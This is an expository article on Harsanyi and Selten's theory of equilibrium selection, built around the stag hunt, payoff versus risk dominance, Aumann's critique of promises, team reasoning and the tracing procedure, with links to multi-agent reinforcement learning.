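# Harsanyi and Selten's Theory of Equilibrium Selection and Its Role in Multi-Agent Learning

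## What problem did Harsanyi and Selten set out to solve?

A game is a model of a situation in which several decision-makers, each with their own aims, jointly determine the outcome. Game theorists usually predict that the players will end up at a Nash equilibrium, where each player has a strategy and none gains by changing only their own. Many games have several Nash equilibria, which can give the players very different payoffs. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which one the players will or should reach. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) proposed criteria that single out one equilibrium as the solution of any non-cooperative game, meaning one in which no outside authority enforces agreements. Computer scientists now face the same problem when they train several AI agents together.

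### A game with three equilibria

The simplest description of a game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies. The players choose independently and at the same time. Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, so a player who is unsure what the others will do picks the strategy with the highest average payoff. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, van Damme (2014) adds the standard assumption that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows the game, knows that the others know it, and so on.

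In the stag hunt, a two-player example, each hunter decides whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. Van Damme (2002), in the handbook survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives the game the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

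A strategy is a best reply to what the other player does if no alternative gives a higher payoff. Against a partner who hunts stag, Stag yields 4 and Hare yields 3, so Stag is the best reply. Against a partner who hunts hare, Stag yields 0 and Hare yields 2, so Hare is the best reply. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, since each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Both are also strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, 3 instead of 4 when the other hunts stag and 0 instead of 2 when the other hunts hare.

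The game also has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each available action. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, the average payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from Hare. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so if both players hunt stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. The equilibrium is not strict, because every strategy then gives the same average payoff of 8/3. The hunters also fail to coordinate in four cases out of nine, when they go after different animals. Players need not actually randomize, since Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a player's mixed strategy can be interpreted as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do.

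John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof does not limit how many equilibria a game can have. Faruk Gul and colleagues later showed that almost every game with *k* equilibria in unmixed strategies has at least 2*k* − 1 equilibria in total. The stag hunt has two equilibria in unmixed strategies and three in total, which is exactly this minimum.

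### The gap in Nash's argument

Nash explained why we should expect a Nash equilibrium in a passage of his Princeton thesis that he left out of his published articles. Harold Kuhn, Harsanyi, Selten, van Damme and others returned to that passage at the Nobel seminar of December 1994, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994).

If the players know a perfect theory of rational play that assigns one strategy to each of them, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, at least one player would gain by switching strategies and would not follow the theory. For example, if the theory assigned Stag to one hunter and Hare to the other, the stag hunter would expect a payoff of 0 and the hare hunter a payoff of 3, and each could do better by switching.

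The argument assumes, as Nash stated openly, that "a rational prediction should be unique". This assumption fails in the stag hunt. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but the argument gives neither player a reason to expect one rather than the other. If one player expects the stag equilibrium and the other expects the hare equilibrium, each plays an equilibrium strategy, but the outcome, with payoffs of 0 and 3, is not an equilibrium.

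A theory could assign each player a set of acceptable strategies instead of a unique one. Van Damme shows that the most permissive theory of this kind allows every strategy that remains after repeatedly eliminating those that are never a best reply to the strategies still left. In the stag hunt, each action is a best reply to itself, so nothing is eliminated and the theory gives the players no guidance.

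Another approach, to which Selten himself contributed most, was to tighten the definition of equilibrium. His trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, for instance, has to remain reasonable when every player makes mistakes with some tiny probability. These refinements eliminate many implausible equilibria, including those that rest on threats no one would carry out. But they cannot choose between the stag hunt's two strict equilibria. A strict equilibrium passes every such test, because a small chance of error by the partner does not overturn a strict preference.

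Nash had met the difficulty too, in his work on bargaining. He modelled a negotiation as a game in which two people each name a demand, and both get what they ask for if the demands are jointly feasible. Every pair of demands that exactly uses up what is available is an equilibrium, so finding the equilibria barely narrows down the outcome. Nash then made the limit of what was feasible uncertain, so that slightly excessive demands still had some chance of success, and examined what happened to the equilibria as this uncertainty shrank to zero. They converged on the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains. Harsanyi and Selten, as van Damme told the seminar, built on this work and deliberately designed their theory to reproduce Nash's bargaining result.

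### Three postulates

van Damme's handbook chapter derives the Harsanyi–Selten theory from three demands on any theory of rational play. It must assign exactly one strategy to each player in each game. The assignment must be self-enforcing, so that no player who knows it wants to depart from it. And it must apply universally, whatever the setting in which a game comes up. Harsanyi and Selten called this last demand the assumption of endogenous expectations: the solution may depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, and the players' expectations have to come out of that structure too. Custom, past play, and the names of the strategies are all off limits.

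The first two demands restate Nash. Endogenous expectations is the contentious one. If a game looks the same from both players' positions, a theory that uses only the game's structure has no basis for treating them differently, so a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. This doesn't narrow the choice in the stag hunt, where all three equilibria are symmetric, but it rules out both strict equilibria in the battle of the sexes. In that game, two people want to meet but disagree about where. In van Damme's version, meeting at one person's favourite place gives that person 5 and the other 1, and failing to meet gives both nothing. The strict equilibria are to meet at one place or the other. The only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, with each person going to their own favourite place with probability 5/6. They then meet 10 times in 36, and each earns 5/6 on average, which is less than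 the 1 that the less favoured person gets in either strict equilibrium. Rational players who accept the postulates must accept this result. The same problem arises when engineers want separately trained agents to coordinate.

A harder case arises when one player can take a sure payoff instead of playing the battle of the sexes. Suppose this player declines it. Many game theorists would read the refusal as a signal, since it makes sense only for someone who expects to meet at their own favourite place. Harsanyi and Selten's postulates rule out such a signal. The remaining game has the same structure as the battle of the sexes played on its own, so it has the same mixed solution, and the other player must conclude that the refusal was a mistake. This seems a serious drawback. But a theory that let a game's history influence its solution could no longer give one answer to the battle of the sexes.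 Van Damme sets out both approaches, calls each coherent, and leaves the reader to choose.

The postulates narrow the set of equilibria but do not select one. To choose among those that remain, the theory relies mainly on payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff, and risk dominance, which favours the one that players unsure of each other's choices would settle on.

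### From a Jerusalem workshop to the 1988 book

Harsanyi and Selten met at a game theory workshop in Jerusalem in 1965, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, and later worked together on projects for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When they met, Harsanyi was developing his best-known method, a way to analyse games in which players do not know one another's payoffs, which he published in 1967 and 1968. Weymark writes in the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* that in most of his work on game theory, Harsanyi aimed to find a unique solution to any game by using the Bayesian account of rationality, in which people hold beliefs as probabilities and maximise their expected payoff. In 1975 Harsanyi published the tracing procedure, which moves continuously from the players' initial beliefs to one equilibrium and became a central part of the joint theory.

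Harsanyi and Selten first released the book in pieces, as working papers of the institute at Bielefeld where Selten taught. Harsanyi and Selten (1980) called the opening chapter *A non-cooperative solution theory with cooperative applications*, which reflects part of their aim. Nash had suggested analysing bargaining and coalition-building by writing the negotiations as moves in a non-cooperative game. This gives an answer only if the larger game has a single solution, so a theory that selected one solution for every non-cooperative game would also solve the cooperative ones. When Harsanyi and Selten (1984) issued the chapter on the solution concept, the title had changed to *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games*.

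Harsanyi, Nash and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, though not for the selection theory. The *Award ceremony speech* credited Harsanyi with the analysis of incomplete information and Selten with the notion of perfection. In two 1995 articles, Harsanyi proposed a new theory of selection in which the tracing procedure plays only a minor part.

### Several equilibria, several learners

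Nash's thesis also contained a quite different defence of equilibrium, which he called the "mass action" interpretation. Here the players need not be rational or even understand the game. They play it repeatedly, notice which strategies do well, and shift towards those. If their play settles down, it settles at an equilibrium. Van Damme notes that the equilibrium need not be unique under this interpretation, because the starting conditions may determine which one the players reach.

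Multi-agent reinforcement learning is, in effect, a large engineering programme along these lines. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In the multi-agent version, as Yang, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, several agents learn at once, so each is adapting to partners or opponents that are also changing.

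The usual model of multi-agent learning is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state, all agents act, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The stag hunt is a stochastic game with one state and one step. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with policies in place of strategies and total expected reward in place of the payoff. Much of the research concerns common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff, as when a team of warehouse robots earns a single score. Players in these games can still face a choice between equilibria, even though their interests don't conflict. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor and score only if both keep left or both keep right have two strict equilibria.

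Researchers in this field often prove that a learning method converges to a Nash equilibrium, but in a game with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt, this may not determine which one the agents reach. Many methods use policy gradients, in which each agent shifts its policy in whatever direction raises its expected reward. Suppose the agents hunt stag with probabilities *x* and *y*. The first agent's reward changes with *x* at the rate 4*y* − (2 + *y*), or 3*y* − 2, so it moves towards Stag when its partner's probability is above 2/3 and towards Hare when it is below. If both agents learn at the same speed in small steps, they end up hunting stag when *x* + *y* starts above 4/3 and hunting hare when it starts below. Each region is its equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the learning process reaches that equilibrium. A theorem that the method converges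 near a strict equilibrium applies to both equilibria, so it doesn't determine whether the agents will earn 4 or 2.

In longer games, the ambiguity can prevent learning from converging. In Nash-Q, an algorithm developed by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, each agent estimates the long-run reward of every joint action in every state. The estimates for one state form a payoff table like the one above. The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of that table and uses its payoff as the value of being in the state. If the state is a stag hunt, its value to each agent is 4, 8/3 or 2, depending on the equilibrium, and agents that use different equilibria make inconsistent plans for the earlier part of the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the convergence proof requires the selected equilibria to have unique values. It also reports that in Hu and Wellman's experiments,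 Nash-Q converged in every trial of a grid game with one set of equilibrium values, compared with 20% for agents that learned independently, and in 68 to 90% of trials of a grid game with three sets.

The common remedy is to choose a selection rule in advance and build it into every agent. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this because small estimation errors could otherwise make the algorithm switch from one equilibrium to another. Its rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total value across agents and breaks ties in favour of the one whose worst-off agent does best. In the stag hunt, the rule selects the equilibrium where both players hunt stag, which has a total value of 8, compared with 16/3 and 4 for the other two. An acknowledged weakness is that large gains for some agents can outweigh poor results for others. The rule also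 requires a designer who can impose it on every agent. Harsanyi and Selten's players have no such designer, so they must reach the same answer separately, from the payoffs alone.

Other researchers let the learning process determine the equilibrium but try to make a preferred one more likely. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) note that local convergence does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* they study the probability that the agents enter the basin of a target equilibrium. The target has to come from a criterion outside the learning process, and their example is payoff dominance.

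## How do payoff dominance and risk dominance rank two equilibria, and which comes first?

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare, and 8/3 on average in the mixed equilibrium, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the other two.

Payoff dominance ranks two equilibria only when the players agree on which is better. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different meeting places, so neither meeting payoff-dominates the other. Both meetings payoff-dominate the mixed equilibrium, but Harsanyi and Selten select the mixed one because they apply payoff dominance only to equilibria that meet their symmetry requirement.

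Risk dominance is meant for players who believe that one of two equilibria is the solution but don't know which. One equilibrium risk-dominates the other if these players eventually conclude, as van Damme puts it, that the other is too risky. For games with two players and two actions each (2×2 games), Harsanyi and Selten turned this idea into a simple calculation.

### Risk dominance in the stag hunt

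The calculation uses deviation losses, meaning what a player loses by leaving an equilibrium when no one else does. In the stag hunt, the loss is 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 at the hare equilibrium.

These are also the losses from guessing wrong about the partner. A hunter loses 1 by choosing Hare when the partner hunts stag, and 2 by choosing Stag when the partner hunts hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p* should therefore choose Stag only if *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 2, which gives the same threshold of 2/3 as before. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do and treats both actions as equally likely should choose Hare, which then averages 2.5 against 2 for Stag.

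To compare the equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses from deviating at each one. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 × 2 = 4 at the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium has the larger product, so it risk-dominates the stag equilibrium.

Multiplying the players' deviation losses has an advantage over adding them when the players differ. Payoffs have no common unit across players, so scaling one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change that player's behaviour. It also multiplies both equilibria's products by ten, which leaves their order unchanged, but it could reverse the order of the sums.

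The product of deviation losses also connects risk dominance to Nash's bargaining result. Suppose two people have to name the same division of 10 units and get nothing if they name different ones. A player who deviates from an agreement loses their whole share, so each player's deviation loss equals their share. The product is 24 for a 6–4 split and 9 for a 9–1 split, so the 6–4 split risk-dominates the 9–1 split. Of the two, Nash's rule of maximising the product of gains would also choose the 6–4 split.

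### Three measures that agree

Van Damme gives two other ways to measure risk in 2×2 games and shows that they always produce the same ranking as the product.

One test for risk dominance adds up the players' thresholds. A player's threshold is the probability of the other player choosing Stag above which Stag is the better choice. If player 1 loses *s*₁ by leaving the stag equilibrium alone and *h*₁ by leaving the hare equilibrium alone, the threshold is *r*₁ = *h*₁/(*s*₁ + *h*₁), and player 2's threshold *r*₂ has the same form. The stag equilibrium risk-dominates if *r*₁ + *r*₂ is below 1, and the hare equilibrium does if the sum is above 1. In the stag hunt, both thresholds are 2/3 and the sum is 4/3, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates.

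The other measure is the area of an equilibrium's stability region. Each point in a square with sides of length 1 represents a pair of beliefs, with the probability that player 1 hunts stag along one side and the probability that player 2 does along the other. An equilibrium's stability region contains the points at which its action is a best reply for both players. In the stag hunt, Stag is a best reply for both where both probabilities are above 2/3, a corner with an area of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Hare is a best reply for both where both probabilities are below 2/3, which has an area of 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of the square, Stag is a best reply for one hunter and Hare for the other.

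The measures agree because they all follow from the areas of the two regions, which are (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) for stag and *r*₁*r*₂ for hare. The stag area minus the hare area is 1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂, so the stag region is larger exactly when the thresholds add up to less than 1. The ratio of the areas is *s*₁*s*₂ to *h*₁*h*₂, which is also the ratio of the two products and is 1 to 4 in the stag hunt.

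A stability region is smaller than a basin of attraction. The policy-gradient learners described earlier end up hunting stag if their starting probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than 4/3, so the stag basin covers 2/9 of the square and the hare basin covers 7/9. Each basin contains the matching stability region and some of the points where the two players' best replies differ.

### The axioms behind the product

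Agreement among three measures doesn't prove that any of them is the right one. Harsanyi and Selten therefore also derived risk dominance from four axioms, stated here for the choice between Stag and Hare:

- **Asymmetry and completeness.** In every game, exactly one of three things is true: the stag equilibrium dominates, the hare equilibrium dominates, or neither does.
- **Symmetry.** If the game looks the same from both players' positions but they prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
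- **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best replies to every belief, the ranking is the same in both.
- **Payoff monotonicity.** Suppose that the stag equilibrium dominates or that neither does. If one player's payoff at the stag equilibrium rises and all other payoffs stay the same, the stag equilibrium then dominates.

Only the product rule satisfies all four. The stag hunt can illustrate the proof. If player 1's payoff from both players hunting stag rises from 4 to 7, player 1's deviation loss at the stag equilibrium rises from 1 to 4. Player 1's threshold therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while player 2's stays at 2/3.

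A version of the battle of the sexes has the same thresholds, 1/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. In this game, both choosing Stag gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, both choosing Hare gives them 1 and 2, and choosing different actions gives both players nothing. Games with the same thresholds have the same best replies, so by best-reply invariance they must have the same risk-dominance ranking. By the symmetry axiom, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other in the battle of the sexes, so neither does in the modified stag hunt.

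The hare equilibrium must therefore dominate in the original game. If the stag equilibrium had dominated there, or if neither had, then by payoff monotonicity raising the payoff from 4 to 7 would have made the stag equilibrium dominate, but it produced a tie.

The same reasoning works in general. If the thresholds add up to 1, the game has the same best replies as some version of the battle of the sexes, so neither equilibrium dominates. If the sum is above 1, raising a player's payoff at the stag equilibrium can lower the sum to 1, as in the example, so the hare equilibrium dominates. If the sum is below 1, raising such a payoff in a tied game can produce a game with the same best replies as this one, so the stag equilibrium dominates.

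### Why payoff dominance breaks best-reply invariance

Payoff dominance cannot satisfy the third axiom. For example, if each hunter pays a fine of 3 whenever their partner hunts stag, the stag hunt becomes the following game.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter's own choice does not affect whether they pay the fine, so the deviation losses are still 1 and 2, and Stag is still worth choosing only if the partner chooses it with probability above 2/3. Risk dominance therefore selects the hare equilibrium in both games. Payoff dominance selects the stag equilibrium in the original game, where it gives each hunter 4 rather than 2, and the hare equilibrium in the new one, where it gives 2 rather than 1. Van Damme notes that the solutions of Harsanyi and Selten's full theory also violate best-reply invariance, because the theory uses payoff dominance.

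The argument for best-reply invariance is that players should ignore, when choosing, any gains and losses that come entirely from the other player's choice. One objection is that these gains and losses can still influence what the players expect of each other. Two hunters who both know they could get 4 each instead of 2 may see this as a reason to expect each other to choose Stag. Much of the dispute over payoff dominance is about whether rational players are justified in expecting this.

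### The 1988 ranking

Payoff dominance and risk dominance rank the two equilibria of the stag hunt in opposite orders. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book gives priority to payoff dominance in such cases. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, note that this priority is absolute for 2×2 games with two strict equilibria. Risk dominance is used only when payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium, so in Harsanyi and Selten's solution to the stag hunt, both players hunt stag.

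*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) summarises the book's reason for putting payoff dominance first. Risk matters only if players are uncertain about what the others will do. When one equilibrium is better for everyone, each player's choice is obvious, so this uncertainty disappears.

This argument is weak because each hunter can be certain of the partner only if the partner is certain of them. If either has doubts, the threshold of 2/3 applies again. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the problem with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and is better for both than declining. But the deviation losses are $10,000 when both accept and $90,000 when both decline,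 so accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

One defence of payoff dominance is based on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and since both know this, they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, when the aim was to derive the solution from the reasoning of individuals. Gold and Colman make a similar objection to "virtual bargaining", a recent theory in which people choose what they would have agreed on. They borrow a point that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made about the social contract: an agreement that people would have made is not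 an agreement, so it gives no one grounds to expect the others to keep it.

### Aumann's argument about promises

The tacit bargaining defence also assumes that talking would help. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, challenged this assumption in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his stag hunt, each player gets 9 if both choose Stag and 7 if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose Stag gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player therefore loses 1 by deviating alone from joint Stag and 7 by deviating alone from joint Hare, so Stag is worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with probability above 7/8.

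The argument also holds for the payoffs used here. Suppose the hunters can talk before choosing but cannot make binding agreements, and one promises to hunt stag. A hunter who intends to keep the promise wants the partner to hunt stag, because that gives 4 instead of 0. A hunter who secretly intends to hunt hare wants the same, because that gives 3 instead of 2. Both have a reason to make the promise, so the partner learns from it only that the speaker wants them to hunt stag, which was already clear from the payoffs. The promise therefore changes neither the partner's beliefs nor the outcome.

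The argument depends on the hare hunter gaining when the partner hunts stag. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 1 whenever the partner hunts hare. A hunter who plans to hunt hare then gets 3 whatever the partner does, and so has no reason to lie. A promise to hunt stag could then be informative. The deviation losses are still 1 and 2, so the two games have the same best replies and the same risk dominance ranking. Whether talk can help therefore depends on payoff differences that are irrelevant under best-reply invariance.

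The economist Joseph Farrell partly disagreed with Aumann. According to Clark and colleagues, he found Aumann's argument compelling if players choose their action before their message, but much less clear if they choose it afterwards. In 1996 Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote that they saw the force of the argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to get hunters to choose the stag. Clark and colleagues' experiments mostly support Aumann. When both players had announced the better equilibrium, they reached it 93% of the time if the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, but only 25% of the time if it paid more when the partner took the risk.

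### The concession and Harsanyi's change of mind

Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book and accepted its main point. They wrote that free communication might not be enough for players to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Players can reach it only if payoff dominance is already "part of the rationality concept they are using." Anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rational play must therefore add it as a separate assumption.

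This kept Stag as the solution but weakened the case for it. Risk dominance follows from axioms about how individuals respond to uncertainty, but payoff dominance now rested on a separate postulate. Gold and Colman report that Harsanyi and Selten regarded this postulate as unsatisfactory and temporary.

Harsanyi later gave up payoff dominance, and Gold and Colman credit Aumann's argument for the change. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each Nash equilibrium will be the outcome, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability. Because the theory doesn't compare payoffs between equilibria, nothing in it favours Stag in the stag hunt, and the less risky equilibrium is the one in which both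 hunt hare.

The new theory also compares all the equilibria at once, whereas the 1988 theory compared them in pairs. Pairwise comparisons are enough in the stag hunt, but in larger games they can form a cycle, with one equilibrium risk-dominating a second, the second a third, and the third the first. A companion article, *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Incomplete Information* (1995), deals with games in which players lack some information, such as one another's payoffs. Van Damme reports that Selten proposed axioms in 1995 for combining the players' individual thresholds into one measure of risk. This measure agrees with the product rule in 2×2 games but can differ from it in larger ones.

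### Team reasoning

Others have tried to give payoff dominance the foundation that Harsanyi and Selten could not find. The best-developed attempt is team reasoning, a theory that the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed in different versions. The philosopher Gold and the psychologist Colman defend it.

Gold and Colman begin with Hi-Lo, a game in which two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. The stag hunt with the fine is a Hi-Lo game in which Hare corresponds to High. The high equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and nearly everyone in experiments chooses High. Yet they argue that the standard assumptions of game theory cannot justify this choice, because High is better only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position.

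A player cannot consistently settle the choice by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low. High would then average 1 and Low 1/2, so a rational partner would foresee this reasoning and choose High with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance also starts from provisional beliefs, but the tracing procedure then revises them until they are consistent with what the players do.

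An ordinary player asks what to do given what they expect the others to do, while a team reasoner asks what the group wants and what their own part is in achieving it. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the pair is for both to hunt stag, so each hunter's part is to hunt stag. Neither needs to predict the other's choice first, provided both know they are reasoning this way.

Caring about the partner would not achieve this. Suppose that each hunter values the average of the two payoffs instead of only their own. The hunters then value a mismatch at 1.5, joint Stag at 4 and joint Hare at 2. The deviation losses become 2.5 at the stag equilibrium and 0.5 at the hare equilibrium, so the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/6 and Stag becomes risk-dominant. But joint Hare is still a strict equilibrium, so the hunters still need a reason to choose one equilibrium over the other. In Hi-Lo, where the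 two players' payoffs are always equal, caring about the partner changes nothing.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what happens when players are unsure whether their partner reasons as a member of the team. In Bacharach's theory, each player reasons this way with some probability, and a team reasoner allows for that probability when maximising the team's expected payoff. If the team's payoff is the sum of the individual payoffs, a mismatch in the stag hunt is worth 3 to the team and joint Hare is worth 4, so a team reasoner who is sure that the partner will hunt hare should also hunt hare. Uncertainty about how the partner reasons therefore brings back the risk that payoff dominance was supposed to remove.

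Sugden requires more assurance before players adopt team reasoning. They must have reason to believe that the others have adopted it too, and everyone must benefit. These conditions protect players from exploitation. In more recent work, Sugden also accepts conventions that are not the best available, as long as everyone does better than they could guarantee themselves alone. Even the low equilibrium of Hi-Lo can then count as a solution, so the theory no longer singles out the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

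Other theories also predict that people will choose High, but Gold and Colman argue that these theories don't show that the choice is rational. Some people may expect others to choose as they do, in which case Stag seems to yield 4 and Hare 2. This reasoning treats a correlation between the players' choices as if one choice caused the other. Other people may assume that their partner picks at random, which leads to High in Hi-Lo but to Hare in the stag hunt, where Hare averages 2.5 and Stag 2.

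Team reasoning is a limited defence of Harsanyi and Selten because it justifies more than payoff dominance. It also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest total, 6, but is not a Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten require every solution to be self-enforcing, so they could use team reasoning only to choose among equilibria.

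Team reasoning also leaves open why a rational person should identify with the group. Bacharach regards this as a matter of psychology, and Sugden as a choice that instrumental rationality cannot evaluate. The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped for a theory of whether the individual or the group ought to act, since individuals can see that a group could achieve outcomes they prefer. Gold and Colman reply that judging the group by the individual's preferences already gives the individual priority. They think any convincing reason to identify with a group will probably be moral, so they conclude only that it is rational to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium if you already see yourself as part of the team.

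### When two of three players prefer another agreement

With more than two players, it also matters which group counts as the team. In an example from Van Damme, player 3 moves first and can either stop the game, which gives all three players 1, or pass the move to players 1 and 2, who then choose between A and B. The payoffs below are listed in the order of players 1, 2 and 3.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
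| A | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

The game has two equilibrium outcomes. In one, player 3 stops because players 1 and 2 are likely enough to choose B. In the other, player 3 passes and the others both choose A. The second outcome gives each player 2 instead of 1, so it payoff-dominates the first, and all three players have reason to agree on it at the start.

Once player 3 has passed, however, player 3 can no longer affect the outcome. Players 1 and 2 get 2 each if both choose A, as agreed, but 3 each if both choose B. If they can talk, they have reason to switch to B, which is also an equilibrium between the two of them. Player 3 would then get 0 and, foreseeing this, would do better to stop.

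Payoff dominance therefore selects the equilibrium in which player 3 passes if it is applied to the whole game, but it selects B if it is applied only to the last stage, where players 1 and 2 choose. When they are expected to play B, player 3 stops and everyone gets 1. Harsanyi and Selten knew of this conflict. Their theory requires the solution of the whole game to agree with the solutions of its later stages, so it selects the outcome that pays everyone 1.

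The same problem arises if all three players choose simultaneously. After they agree on the outcome that pays each of them 2, players 1 and 2 could still meet in secret and arrange to both choose B.

Some game theorists have responded by requiring that no group of players can gain by deviating together. The strongest version of this requirement, which Aumann proposed in 1959, leaves the prisoner's dilemma with no solution. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker version, coalition-proof equilibrium, which has to withstand only those deviations that no smaller group of the deviating players would want to abandon in turn. It rules out the agreement that gives each player 2 in van Damme's example, but games with more than two players may have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Van Damme prefers Nash's approach of treating any talks or side deals as moves in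 the game.

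## How does the tracing procedure turn uncertain beliefs into an equilibrium?

The product of deviation losses ranks equilibria only in 2×2 games, so Harsanyi and Selten needed a more general definition of risk dominance for larger ones. They give each player a prior, a set of probabilities describing what the others initially expect that player to do. The tracing procedure then adjusts plans and expectations together until they form an equilibrium. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if the procedure, starting from a prior built from the two, ends at the first.

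### From the prior to the game

The simpler version is the linear tracing procedure. It uses a number *t* that runs from 0 to 1. For each value of *t* there is an auxiliary game with the same players and actions, in which each player's payoff is

*t* × (payoff against what the others actually play) + (1 − *t*) × (payoff against the prior).

When *t* is 0, the others' actual choices don't affect a player's payoff, so each player chooses a best reply to the prior. Each player usually has only one best reply, so the auxiliary game usually has a single equilibrium. It need not be an equilibrium of the real game, because the players are responding to the prior rather than to each other's actual strategies. When *t* is 1, the prior no longer matters and the auxiliary game is the real game. The procedure follows the equilibrium continuously from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, and the equilibrium at the end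 of the path is the trace of the prior.

With two players, the formula means that each player at stage *t* acts as if the other will follow their current plan with probability *t* and the prior with probability 1 − *t*. Van Damme therefore interprets *t* as the players' confidence in the solution they have reached so far.

### Two traces in the stag hunt

A hunter should choose Stag only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3. Suppose the prior is that player 1 hunts stag with probability 0.6 and player 2 does so with probability 0.9. At *t* = 0, player 1 expects player 2 to hunt stag with probability 0.9 and plans to hunt stag, while player 2 expects player 1 to hunt stag with probability only 0.6 and plans to hunt hare.

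As *t* rises, each hunter gives more weight to the other's plan. Player 2 plans Hare, so player 1's belief that player 2 will hunt stag falls as 0.9(1 − *t*) and would reach 2/3 at *t* ≈ 0.26. Player 1 plans Stag, so player 2's belief that player 1 will hunt stag rises as 0.6 + 0.4*t* and reaches 2/3 at *t* = 1/6 (about 0.17). Player 2 therefore switches first. At that point player 2 is indifferent, and the path stays connected because player 2's probability of Stag moves from 0 to 1 while *t* stays fixed. Both hunters now plan Stag, and each grows more confident in the other as *t* rises further, so the trace ends with both hunting stag.

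If the prior for player 2 is lowered from 0.9 to 0.7 and player 1's stays at 0.6, the starting plans are the same, but player 1's belief now falls as 0.7(1 − *t*) and reaches 2/3 at *t* ≈ 0.05, long before player 2 would switch. Player 1 then switches to hare, player 2 has no reason to change, and the trace ends with both hunting hare.

More generally, when the prior *p*₁ for player 1 is below 2/3 and the prior *p*₂ for player 2 is above 2/3, the trace ends at Stag if *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 is greater than 1 and at Hare if it is less than 1. The same rule holds with the players exchanged. If both priors are above 2/3, or both are below, the players choose the same action from the start and neither switches.

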